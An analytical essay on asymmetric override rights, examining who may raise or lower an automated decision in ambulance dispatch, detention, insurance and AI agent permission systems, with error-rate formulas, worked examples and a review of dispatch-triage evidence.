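# Asymmetric Override Rights: Who May Raise and Who May Lower an Automated Decision

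## What a one-way override is

An emergency dispatcher who uses the Medical Priority Dispatch System may send more help than the system's code calls for, but generally not less. The system is a script of questions, usually on a screen, that turns a caller's answers into a code such as 12-D-2, for continuous or multiple seizures. Each ambulance agency decides in advance which crew a code brings and whether that crew drives with lights and siren. According to *Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001), an extract from the dispatch academy's textbook, the dispatcher can always send a higher response than planned "if circumstances warrant it", but may send a lower one only if the patient or the situation has since improved.

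An asymmetric override right is a right to change a system's decision that is easier to use in one direction than in the other. The extreme case is a one-way override, which allows changes in only one direction. These rights appear wherever software sorts cases and someone can still step in, including in hospitals, insurance companies, courts, social media platforms and the programs that let AI agents run commands on a computer. The reviewer is whoever can change the system's decision, whether a person or another model.

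The usual argument for the dispatcher's right is that no script covers everything. Braunschweiger's *Green vs. Yellow*, a column for dispatchers, describes a caller with a mild headache, which the software codes at the low ALPHA level. The caller says he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness soon after such headaches begin, so he needs the higher CHARLIE level. The screen shows in green the code that fits his answers, and in yellow the higher codes the call-taker can pick instead. But when Braunschweiger asks dispatchers in training classes whether their agency lets them use the yellow codes, the answer is "invariably" no. Many agencies bought the software to remove subjective judgement from the decision, and they don't want dispatchers to use their own judgement to raise or lower a code.

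England's 999 service has a milder version. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) sets response times for four main categories of call, from C1, with a mean target of seven minutes, to C4, where nine in ten patients should wait no more than three hours. A clinician or control-room manager can upgrade a call on judgement alone, for instance because the patient has waited too long. NHS England calls this "overrule", a term it uses only for upgrades. To lower a category, staff must triage the patient again with an approved tool and follow its result. Until October 2023, a call handler who rang a patient back could not lower the category even that way. The English rule is therefore asymmetric but not one-way, since staff can also lower a category, though this takes more work than raising it.

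### Two meanings of "escalate"

People who write these rules use "escalate" to mean either changing the level of a case, as when a dispatcher turns a C3 call into a C2, or handing the case to someone senior. SECAmb's *EOC Call Handling Procedure* (2026), the control-room manual of an ambulance trust in south-east England, uses the second sense when a telecare company has heard nothing from the scene and asks for another ambulance. The call handler must escalate the request to a team leader or manager, though nobody has yet decided that the patient is more urgent. Engineers who build AI agents often use the second sense too. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), to escalate is to suspend the agent, send the decision to a person or program with more authority, and resume only when an answer comes back.

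From here on, to escalate a case means only to move it to a more restrictive, more urgent or more heavily guarded level, and to de-escalate it means to move it back down. Passing a case to someone with more authority without changing its level is a referral, and that person may then raise or lower the level. Referrals make many one-way rules less strict in practice. For example, a call handler who may not downgrade a call can often refer it to a clinician who may.

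Escalating is the safe choice only in some settings. It sends more help sooner on a 999 call, but in a police station it can deprive someone of their liberty. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites observers who found that the scores guided whether officers charged a suspect or released them onto a rehabilitation programme. If a police force copied the dispatch rule and let officers raise a risk level but never lower it, the public might gain some protection, but officers could not lower the rating of a suspect whom the tool had wrongly classed as high risk.

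Even in dispatch, escalation harms some people, though they are harder to see. Clawson and Dernocoeur say that priority dispatch replaced an older idea that "more is better", and that advanced crews are always fewer than basic ones. An advanced crew sent to a sprained ankle is not available for a cardiac arrest across town. A rule to err on the side of caution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whom the caution protects.

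### Four features of any design

Any override right can be described by who holds it, whether it lets them raise the decision, lower it, or both, what using it requires, and what happens if nobody acts.

The holder of an override right may be a person, the system itself or a second model. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* describes a service in which human operators moved the urgency of a request up or down by one or two steps. The software could also upgrade a request by itself, for instance when the patient had ongoing chest pain. NHS England lets ambulance services automate an overrule, so that a call moves up the queue after a set wait. The permitted direction therefore depends on the holder, and one workflow can contain several rights that allow changes in different directions.

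The direction of an override also determines how the system's and the reviewer's judgements combine. If the reviewer can only escalate, a case ends up escalated whenever either of them flags it (an either-flags rule). If the reviewer can only de-escalate, a case stays escalated only when both flag it (a both-flag rule). The two rules lead to different mistakes even with the same reviewer and the same software.

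An override may require nothing, a written reason, or a supervisor's consent, or it may be impossible. Braunschweiger wants call-takers to document why they overrode a code and the agency's quality unit to review those calls afterwards. In Ohio SACWIS, the state's case-management system for child welfare, a caseworker can move a family's risk level one step up or down from the calculated score and must enter a detailed reason. Unlike the dispatch rule, this allows a change of the same size in both directions. On-screen warnings can be soft stops, which a user can dismiss, or hard stops, which a user cannot pass alone.

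The same act can also be harder for some people than for others. A SECAmb call handler who suspects a hoax must still triage the call in the normal way, unless a team leader or manager says otherwise. Only the duty manager may de-escalate by deciding not to send anyone, and must record why.

The default is the decision that takes effect if nobody intervenes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) borrows a related distinction between constitutive and corrective reviewers. The process produces nothing without a constitutive reviewer's contribution, so that reviewer's absence causes delay. A corrective reviewer can only prevent or alter the result of a process that otherwise runs to its end, so if that reviewer is absent, every error gets through.

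Defaults can also protect people when a reviewer is busy. NHS England allows a control room to hold back certain C2 calls for up to five minutes while a clinician checks whether they suit a telephone assessment, and for up to ten more while they wait for that assessment. In normal operation, if the time runs out, the call returns to its original position in the dispatch queue, though the patient has lost some minutes.

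The table applies the four features to five designs.

| Design | To escalate is to | Who holds the right | Open direction | Cost of using it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch | Send more help, or send it faster | Dispatcher | Up | Nothing or a written reason; some agencies forbid it | The response planned for the code goes out |
| Scan triage | Move a scan up the radiologist's queue | Software | Up | Nothing | The radiologist reads the scan in its usual turn |
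| Insurance denials (California) | Deny care as medically unnecessary | Clinician | Both; the software may not deny alone | A clinical decision on the case | No denial takes effect |
| Immigration detention (US) | Detain | Officer | Down, from a tool that cannot recommend release | A supervisor's consent | The person stays in detention |
| Coding agents | Block a command, or ask first | User | Down | A click or a change of settings; some blocks are fixed | The command does not run |

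In both of the last two rows, a person can only loosen what the software has tightened, and the restriction stays in place if nobody acts. This design needs a much stronger justification when it is used for detention, because a person has to wait in a cell if the officer is absent, whereas a coding agent with an absent user only loses an afternoon of work.

### Formal and real authority

A rulebook can settle all four features and still leave open who controls the outcome. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who must choose among projects that look identical at first. By spending effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and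 the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because some projects would be disastrous and a blind choice might land on one. Her expected payoff is

*u* = *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The middle term represents the agent's real authority. With probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, his proposal goes through because she knows too little to judge it.

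The same arithmetic works with a reviewer in place of the principal and an automated system in place of the agent. Suppose the reviewer has time to understand one case in ten, and the system has a usable recommendation in nine out of ten. The system then decides 81% of cases and the reviewer 10%, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to act. If the reviewer, when informed, agrees with the system four times in five, she will overrule it in fewer than 2% of cases. An outsider who saw only that figure could not tell her apart from a colleague who studies every file and nearly always agrees, so a low override rate is weak evidence of how a reviewer works.

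A reviewer need not be lazy to rubber-stamp decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is the best a poorly informed principal can do. They list overload and urgency, both common in control rooms, among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems, which can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how to frame the trade-offs, while the managers keep the formal sign-off.

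Aghion and Tirole's principal knows when she is uninformed, but real reviewers are prone to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contrary information, so that people miss problems the system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

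These ideas lead to a practical test of any override right. A reviewer has real authority if the outcome changes when they disagree, and only formal authority if it doesn't, whatever the policy says.

Poland's public employment service failed this test for much of its staff. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and client advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so in practice advisers in those offices could not change a job seeker's group even when they disagreed with the algorithm.

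Several authors have tried to list what a reviewer needs to pass. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that the person must be able to request further checks, and warns that approval otherwise risks becoming ceremonial. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds time, expertise and protection within the organisation, and calls for explicit tests of reviewing power instead of the bare claim that a human is in the loop. These lists help explain why a design fails but are less useful for showing that one works, since an organisation can tick every item and still have reviewers whose objections have no effect.

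The test only works when reviewers disagree with the system, and automation bias can prevent them from disagreeing. Dratsch and colleagues got around this by planting wrong suggestions and seeing who caught them. Without planted errors, an investigator has to find cases where the system was wrong and check what the reviewer did.

For an asymmetric right, the test also has to be run once in each direction. A dispatcher who thinks a code is too low can send a better crew, which changes the outcome. If she thinks the code is too high but nothing about the patient has improved, the crew goes anyway. She has authority over only one kind of mistake, and a policy worded only as "the dispatcher can override the system" doesn't make that clear.

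## What a one-way override does to errors

A reviewer who can only escalate may catch cases that the system missed, but will add some false alarms and can never remove one. A reviewer who can only de-escalate may remove false alarms, but will add some misses. A miss is a serious case (one that belongs at the higher level) left at the lower level, and a false alarm is a non-serious case moved up. The size of each effect depends on how accurate the system and the reviewer are, as measured by sensitivity (the share of serious cases flagged) and specificity (the share of non-serious cases left alone).

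### The formulas for the two rules

Let the system have sensitivity *s*₁ and specificity *p*₁, and the reviewer *s*₂ and *p*₂. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. An escalate-only right produces the either-flags rule, under which a serious case stays at the lower level only if both overlook it. The chance of that is (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂). A non-serious case stays there only if both leave it alone. The rule as a whole therefore has

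sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)

specificity = *p*₁·*p*₂

A de-escalate-only right produces the both-flag rule, and the formulas change places:

sensitivity = *s*₁·*s*₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the same formulas for any number of medical tests. In medicine, the either-flags rule is also called "believe the positive" and the both-flag rule "believe the negative". No rate can exceed 1, so even a perfect reviewer with an escalate-only right cannot raise specificity above the system's own *p*₁.

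In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the two rules in organisations, asking how a firm's structure combines people's errors in rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one evaluator approves it. In a hierarchy, it needs approval at every level. If escalating a case counts as approving a project, an escalate-only right creates a small polyarchy and a de-escalate-only right creates a small hierarchy. This is easy to get backwards when people are approving the lenient outcome. If three officials must all agree before a detainee goes free, the chain is a hierarchy for release but an either-flags rule for detention.

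### A worked example

Suppose a system sorts 1,000 cases, of which 100 are serious. It has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so on its own it produces 20 misses and 90 false alarms. The reviewer is a little less accurate, at 0.70 and 0.85, and makes errors independently of the system. The table divides the cases by who flags them. Its counts are averages, so some end in a half.

| Who flags the case | Serious cases | Non-serious cases | Non-serious cases per serious case |
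|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 13.5 | 0.24 |
| System only | 24 | 76.5 | 3.2 |
| Reviewer only | 14 | 121.5 | 8.7 |
| Neither | 6 | 688.5 | 115 |

With an escalate-only right, the first three rows end up escalated, which leaves 6 misses and 211.5 false alarms. With a de-escalate-only right, only the first row stays escalated, which leaves 44 misses and 13.5 false alarms.

Which result is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Compared with the system alone, the escalate-only right adds the "reviewer only" row, which catches 14 more serious cases but adds 121.5 false alarms. It helps only if a miss does more harm than 121.5 ÷ 14, or about 8.7, false alarms. The de-escalate-only right drops the "system only" row, which removes 76.5 false alarms but adds 24 misses. It helps only if a miss does less harm than 76.5 ÷ 24, or about 3.2, false alarms. If a miss does as much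 harm as 3.2 to 8.7 false alarms, the organisation would do better to let the system decide alone than to grant either right.

Both limits depend on the share of serious cases. If only 10 cases in 1,000 were serious and everyone's accuracy stayed the same, the limits would rise elevenfold, to about 95 and 35. A one-way right that suits an emergency line could therefore do harm in a screening programme where nearly everyone is healthy. Böttcher and Felder examined tests for prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and coronary artery disease. In all three, the best rule depended on the combination of how likely the disease was and how the harm of needless treatment compared with the benefit of treating the sick. For some combinations, a single test did best.

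The two rights also involve different amounts of work. The system flags 170 of the 1,000 cases. A de-escalate-only reviewer has to read only those, while an escalate-only reviewer has to read the other 830.

### What happens when more reviewers can escalate

After a serious miss, an organisation may well add another check. If each new reviewer can only escalate, false alarms accumulate quickly. With three such reviewers in a row, each as accurate as the one described above, misses fall to about 0.5, but false alarms rise to 900 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.85³), or about 403, which means that nearly half of the people whose cases are not serious get the treatment meant for serious ones.

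Each reviewer also contributes less than the last. The first adds 8.7 false alarms for every serious case caught, the second about 25 and the third about 70, because few serious cases remain to be caught while most of the non-serious ones can still be flagged by mistake. Three reviewers in a row who could only de-escalate would instead produce less than one false alarm and about 73 misses.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compared such chains with committees that can choose how many votes a decision needs. They found that as a committee grows, the number of votes it requires should also grow, but by less than the number of new members. A chain of escalate-only reviewers breaks this rule because one flag is enough however long the chain becomes. If the system and the three reviewers instead all judged every case, and a case went up only when at least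 two of the four flagged it, there would be about 6.5 misses and 84 false alarms. That is nearly as few misses as with one escalate-only reviewer and fewer false alarms than the system produces alone, but all three reviewers would have to read every case.

### What happens when errors overlap

These figures all assume independent errors, but real checks often fail on the same cases. A caller who plays down his chest pain may mislead both the dispatch software and the nurse who reads its summary. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when the results of two tests are positively dependent, the second test is less sensitive among people whom the first one cleared. This matters for an escalate-only reviewer, whose job is to catch cases that the first check wrongly cleared.

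In the worked example, suppose the flags have a correlation of 0.5 among serious cases and also among non-serious ones. The escalate-only right then leaves about 15 misses instead of 6, and 163 false alarms instead of 211.5. The reviewer repeats more of the system's false alarms and so adds fewer new ones, but she also finds far fewer of its misses. The right now helps only if a miss does more harm than about 15 false alarms. The de-escalate-only right weakens as well, with about 35 misses and 62 false alarms, and helps only if a miss does less harm than about 1.9 false alarms. Neither right helps between those two ratios, a wider range than without the correlation.

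*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives a limit on each rule's errors that holds whatever the correlation. The false alarm rate of the either-flags rule cannot exceed the sum of the two separate rates, and the sensitivity of the both-flag rule cannot fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus one. For this system and reviewer, the first rule can produce at most 225 false alarms and the second at most 50 misses.

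Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, show how wrong the independence assumption can be. They used Oxford records of 1,309 patients who took a stool test for colorectal cancer twice. The first test had a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. If errors were independent, referring everyone with at least one positive result should have raised sensitivity to 0.990 and cut specificity to 0.811. Instead, sensitivity stayed at 0.900, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, and specificity fell to 0.864, with 48 more false positives. With only ten cancers in the data, the true gain in sensitivity could be well above zero, but the estimate of extra false positives is much more certain because it comes from 1,299 patients without cancer.

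Language models that check each other's work have the same problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. They estimated the correlation between the judgements behind the votes, which averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families and had a median of 1.00 for one model asked repeatedly about the same item. A majority vote among three runs of one model was hardly better than a single run. In their theoretical model, as correlation rises, requiring only one approval rescues fewer good proposals, and requiring everyone's approval stops fewer bad ones. As the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single member. A company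 that has a second copy of the same model review an agent's commands may therefore gain little from the second check.

Li and Hai also found that the choice of voting rule matters more than modelling correlation. Setting the required number of votes according to the relative severity of the two mistakes cut average losses by about 13% compared with majority voting. Accounting for correlation as well increased the reduction to about 16%.

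### What happens when reviewers relax

A reviewer's accuracy can also change because another check exists. In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz treat each person's error rates as fixed, but say that in general these rates depend on how the organisation works. A reviewer may search less carefully if she thinks a colleague or a program has already looked. Psychologists call this social loafing when it happens in teams.

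*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this in two laboratory experiments that imitated mammogram reading. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a rare target, the letter E. In the first experiment, pairs inspected the images one after the other without seeing each other's marks. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Two independent inspectors of that ability should have found about 64% between them. The pairs found 70.9%, so there was no sign that they had put in less effort. They also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair against 1.6 for people alone, as expected under the either-flags rule.

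In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter of the session the marks stopped, and second inspectors had to find nine targets unaided. They found 3.05 on average, against 3.21 for people working alone, a difference too small to count as evidence of harm. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, participants handled several tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less and found fewer defects. Reviewers in busy control rooms are probably more like those participants than like people who have only one screen to watch.

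An escalate-only reviewer has a further disadvantage because people tend to overlook things they rarely find, which Cymek calls the low-prevalence effect. In the worked example, only 20 of the 830 cases the system leaves alone are serious, about 1 in 42, while nearly half of the 170 flagged cases are. The same person may therefore be less sensitive when she searches for the system's misses than when she checks its alarms, and testing her accuracy on an even mix of cases would not show this difference. If she becomes so lax that she never disagrees with the system, the result is 20 misses and 90 false alarms whichever right she holds.

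### Why the case for one-way rights depends on imperfect reviewers

A reviewer who can move cases both ways can choose never to lower one, which gives the either-flags rule, or never to raise one, which gives the both-flag rule. She therefore has every policy available under a one-way right, and if she always picks the best policy, she must do at least as well as she would with that right. Sah and Stiglitz make the same point about organisations. When evaluation costs almost nothing, a committee that can set its own voting threshold cannot do worse than a hierarchy or a polyarchy, since each of those is a committee with the threshold fixed at one end.

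How much the reviewer gains depends on how much the cases differ. If a miss is always as bad as 20 false alarms, the best policy in the worked example is to escalate every row of the table except the last, and an escalate-only right already allows that. Now suppose that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms in half of the cases and only 2 in the other half, and that the reviewer can tell which is which. The system alone then makes errors equivalent to 310 false alarms. If the reviewer overrides only where it helps, the total falls to about 296 when she may only de-escalate, about 231 when she may only escalate, and about 217 when she may do both.

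A reviewer gains more if she can see how sure the system was. Suppose the system scores a case just below its cut-off, and the reviewer has doubts that are not quite enough for a flag. If a case is flagged only when at least one of them flags it, this one stays unflagged, although two separate near-flags may together be stronger evidence than one weak flag. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to combine the two signals is to compare how probable they are together in a serious case and in a non-serious one. Neither one-way rule, raise-only or lower-only, always does this.

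Few reviewers combine evidence so well. If the reviewer in the worked example had a two-way right and followed her own opinion, she would produce 30 misses and 135 false alarms, more of each than the system alone. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, her weighted error total would be 735, compared with 490 for the system alone and 331.5 if the same reviewer, with the same opinions, could only escalate. A one-way right improves the result here because it prevents her from overriding the system's correct flags.

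Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. They propose another remedy, which allows changes in both directions. A person and a machine judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In the worked example, if the second reviewer is as good as the first and errors are still independent, this gives about 17 misses and 43 false alarms, both fewer than with the system alone. The second reviewer sees only 236 of the 1,000 cases. On six real datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and rearrest prediction, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it still needs a first person to judge every case without seeing the machine's answer, which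 would be feasible for few of the systems that use one-way rights.

Bias is a different reason to limit a reviewer. Economists treat it as a delegation problem, in which a principal wants to use an agent's information but knows that his preferences lean one way. As *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, limiting the agent's discretion stops him from choosing against the principal's interests but also makes decisions less responsive to the facts. In the standard model, the right action equals the state of the world *θ*, a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent sees, and he always prefers an action higher by a fixed amount *b*. If the principal knows how likely each state is, under a fairly mild condition her best policy is to let him choose freely within a range. A one-way override is a range of this kind, with the system's decision at one end. The model therefore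 supports preventing the reviewer from changing decisions in the direction he leans, for instance by removing the power to escalate from staff whom managers blame only for misses.

He and colleagues ask what changes if the principal has no idea which states are likely and wants to limit her worst possible loss. If the rule must be fixed, partial limits don't help her, so she should let the agent choose freely if *b* is at most 1/2 and otherwise decide everything in advance. She can do better by varying the limits at random. The best random rule always offers a default action, forbids the actions just above it and sometimes allows a range further up, so the agent leaves the default only when the facts call for a large change. Although few organisations would set a reviewer's powers at random, the gap above the default resembles a familiar rule that staff may not make small upward adjustments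 but may make a large one in an exceptional case.

### Mistaken escalations that nobody discovers

To choose between these designs, an organisation has to know how many errors of each kind it makes, but some escalations prevent it from finding out. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial, and if a permission system blocks an AI agent's command, nobody learns whether it would have done any damage. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detention hides the outcomes that risk tools exist to predict. The problem also affects studies of human judgement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which evaluates a pretrial risk tool in Wisconsin, has no record of how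 defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

The worked example shows how this distorts an organisation's view of its own rule. If the higher level is detention, the escalate-only right produces 6 visible errors, all releases that went wrong, and 211.5 hidden ones, which are needless detentions. The de-escalate-only right produces 44 visible errors and 13.5 hidden ones. Anyone who counts only visible errors will conclude that the escalate-only right is about seven times better, however much harm the needless detentions do. Managers who add another escalate-only check after each visible error will see their count of visible errors fall every time.

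Retraining the software on past cases does not solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes learns how risky the people earlier decision-makers released are. It may be wrong about the people they detained, who could differ in ways the records do not show.

Which errors stay hidden depends on what escalation does. When an ambulance crew arrives and finds only a sprained ankle, dispatchers can learn that they sent too much help. In child welfare, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observable only if the agency investigates, so those outcomes are unknown for cases it doesn't investigate. Medical screening often has the same problem, because doctors may give the definitive test only to patients whose first result was positive,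 so some missed cases stay unknown. Mistaken escalations go uncorrected mainly where escalating prevents the feared event, as detaining a person or blocking a command does.

Statisticians can recover part of what is missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if a judge saw things that are not in the data, the evidence generally yields only a range of possible error rates. A single estimate requires two conditions: the recorded facts must account for the judge's choices, and every kind of defendant must have had some chance of release. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, and if no court ever releases such a defendant, no data can show how one would have behaved. A strict one-way rule violates the second condition in the same way when officials may never lower a system's high-risk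 rating and that rating always leads to detention. Cases in which someone overruled the system and released a defendant would have been the main evidence on whether its high ratings were right.

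## The view that caution may be added but not removed

Ambulance dispatch is a good setting for an escalate-only right because dispatchers can learn from crews when they have sent too much help. Escalating here means sending more help or sending it sooner.

The main argument for the right is that only one of the two mistakes is permanent. A crew sent to a sprained ankle can leave for the next call, but a patient whose heart has stopped may die before anyone corrects a code that was too low. Scott and Clawson (2026), in *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, compare dispatch to putting in golf, where a ball hit too hard may do no great harm but one that stops short can never go in. Trauma surgeons have a similar preference. According to *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, the American College of Surgeons recommends rates of 5–10% for under-triage (rating patients too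 low) in the field and 30–50% for over-triage. There are no agreed rates for dispatch.

A second argument is that pressure mostly leads to calls being made less urgent. A control room that is short of ambulances gains time by lowering a call's urgency, and raising it usually makes the control room's work harder. A paper from Medway Council, in Kent, describes a project from the years when English ambulance services had to reach 75% of "Red" calls within eight minutes. Calls from NHS 111, the telephone advice line, arrived with an urgency level, and the project moved those at the second-highest level, R2, to a new level, R3, which allowed up to ten extra minutes for clinical review. But an escalate-only rule for call handlers would not have prevented this, because the change applied to a whole category of calls, regardless of any call handler's judgement.

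Pressure can also lead staff to upgrade calls if the targets reward it. Under NHS England's *AmbSYS specification* (2026), the response clock restarts on an upgraded call only if a clinical assessment tool determined the higher category. Without that condition, a control room could improve the recorded time on a late call by upgrading it on judgement alone.

The third argument is that a one-way rule is easy to audit. If a code is lower than the caller's answers require and nothing about the patient has changed, the auditor has found a breach and need not decide how ill the patient was. Under a two-way right, she would have to judge the reason for each reduction. Designers of AI agents make a similar argument for rules under which any prohibition overrides any permission. Still, an organisation can keep good records while allowing changes in both directions. Monterey County, California, lets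 an ambulance's priority go up or down when the dispatch protocol or responders on scene supply new information, and requires dispatchers to record every change.

### How the dispatch protocol works

In the Medical Priority Dispatch System, the call-taker first asks entry questions, such as whether the patient is awake, then chooses the protocol for the main complaint and reads out its key questions. Once the caller has answered enough of them, the software, ProQA, shows a code. In the code 10-C-3, the 10 stands for chest pain, the C for the CHARLIE level and the 3 for the particular finding. The six levels, from lowest to highest, are OMEGA, ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE, DELTA and ECHO. Scott and Clawson count about 900 codes, or nearly 3,300 with all their suffixes.

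A patient aged 35 or over who has chest pain, breathes normally and has no other symptoms gets the code 10-C-3. The protocol's generic response is one advanced ambulance without lights and siren. If the patient is also clammy or has had a heart attack before, the code moves to the DELTA level, and the usual response is an advanced crew with lights and siren. The same symptom can count differently under different complaints. A patient who is not alert gets a CHARLIE code if the complaint is diabetes but a DELTA code if it is a suspected head injury, because severe head trauma may need surgery quickly.

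The call-taker can accept the code that ProQA shows or, if the agency and its medical director have approved overrides, select a higher one. Braunschweiger says the override is only for cases in which the call-taker believes the planned resources will be inadequate to assess or care for the patient. The higher code ends in zero, as in 10-C-0, so the quality unit can find every override, read the documented reason and consult the medical director if necessary.

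Dispatchers may only add caution to a call, but each agency writes its own table of responses to the codes, so it can add or remove caution for thousands of calls at once. Scott and Clawson, for example, describe a growing practice of sending crews to all BRAVO calls without lights and siren, and say it appears to be very safe.

Officials who can set their own dispatch priorities often use that power to add caution. Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, studied 96,099 ambulance dispatches in the Quebec City region, where officials use the protocol's codes but assign their own priorities. Crews judged 79.7% of the patients stable. When the researchers applied the protocol's standard priorities to these calls, counting CHARLIE and above as urgent, sensitivity was 90.0% and specificity was 32.6%. Quebec's own priorities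 were more cautious, with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 25.0%.

In June 2023 a provincial committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered the priority of 24. Between 2022 and 2023, sensitivity rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. About one patient in five was unstable, so these shifts amount to roughly eleven more stable patients coded as urgent for each additional unstable patient caught. Other changes between the two years may account for part of the difference.

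The protocol's owners reject the charge of over-triage. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) object that the study treats CHARLIE, DELTA and ECHO calls as equally urgent, although the generic response to a code like 10-C-3 involves no siren. They also argue that a patient can be at real risk during the call and stable when the crew arrives. The first objection is fair but cannot explain the whole result, because crews found 51% of patients stable even in Quebec's highest category, which covers immediate threats to life such as cardiac arrest. The second is harder to test because nobody examines the patient during the call.

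### Do dispatchers' upgrades find sicker patients?

An escalate-only right catches more serious cases for each false alarm if the reviewer can tell which cases the system has rated too low. Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*, looked for this skill in a year of data from the London Ambulance Service. They compared patients whom dispatchers had moved from CHARLIE to the higher DELTA priority with those left at CHARLIE, and patients moved up to ECHO with those left at DELTA. If dispatchers could spot sicker patients, the upgraded groups should have had more cardiac arrests and more "blue-ins", cases in which the crew judged that the patient needed emergency transport to hospital.

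The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common among upgraded patients.

| Comparison | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded to DELTA against left at CHARLIE | Blue-in | 0.89 | 0.34 to 2.33 |
| Upgraded to DELTA against left at CHARLIE | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 41.14 |
| Upgraded to ECHO against left at DELTA | Blue-in | 1.17 | 0 to 7.12 |
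| Upgraded to ECHO against left at DELTA | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 70.05 |

Clawson and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the study "contradicts the belief" that dispatchers can accurately perceive when a patient needs more help than the protocol indicates. The first interval is compatible with upgraded patients having anywhere from about a third of the odds of a blue-in to more than twice the odds. The cardiac arrest results are weaker still. An odds ratio of zero means that no upgraded patient had an arrest, and the upper limits of 41 and 70 show that the groups were too small to rule out even large increases in the odds. The study found no sign that dispatchers had this skill, but it could easily have missed a useful amount of it.

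The outcomes may also not capture everything an upgrade is meant to achieve. A patient may need an extra responder without being sicker, and a faster crew may treat someone well enough that the journey to hospital is no longer urgent. Braunschweiger cites the study in support of ProQA's "proven accuracy in coding", but the study tested whether dispatchers improved on the codes, not whether the codes were right.

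The researchers also had an interest in the result, which favours the script over the dispatcher's judgement. Four of the five called themselves "stewards" of the protocol in the 2025 letter about Quebec. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication. The wider literature offers little help. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review of 18 articles, rates the evidence on dispatch systems as low to very low and found only one prospective study.

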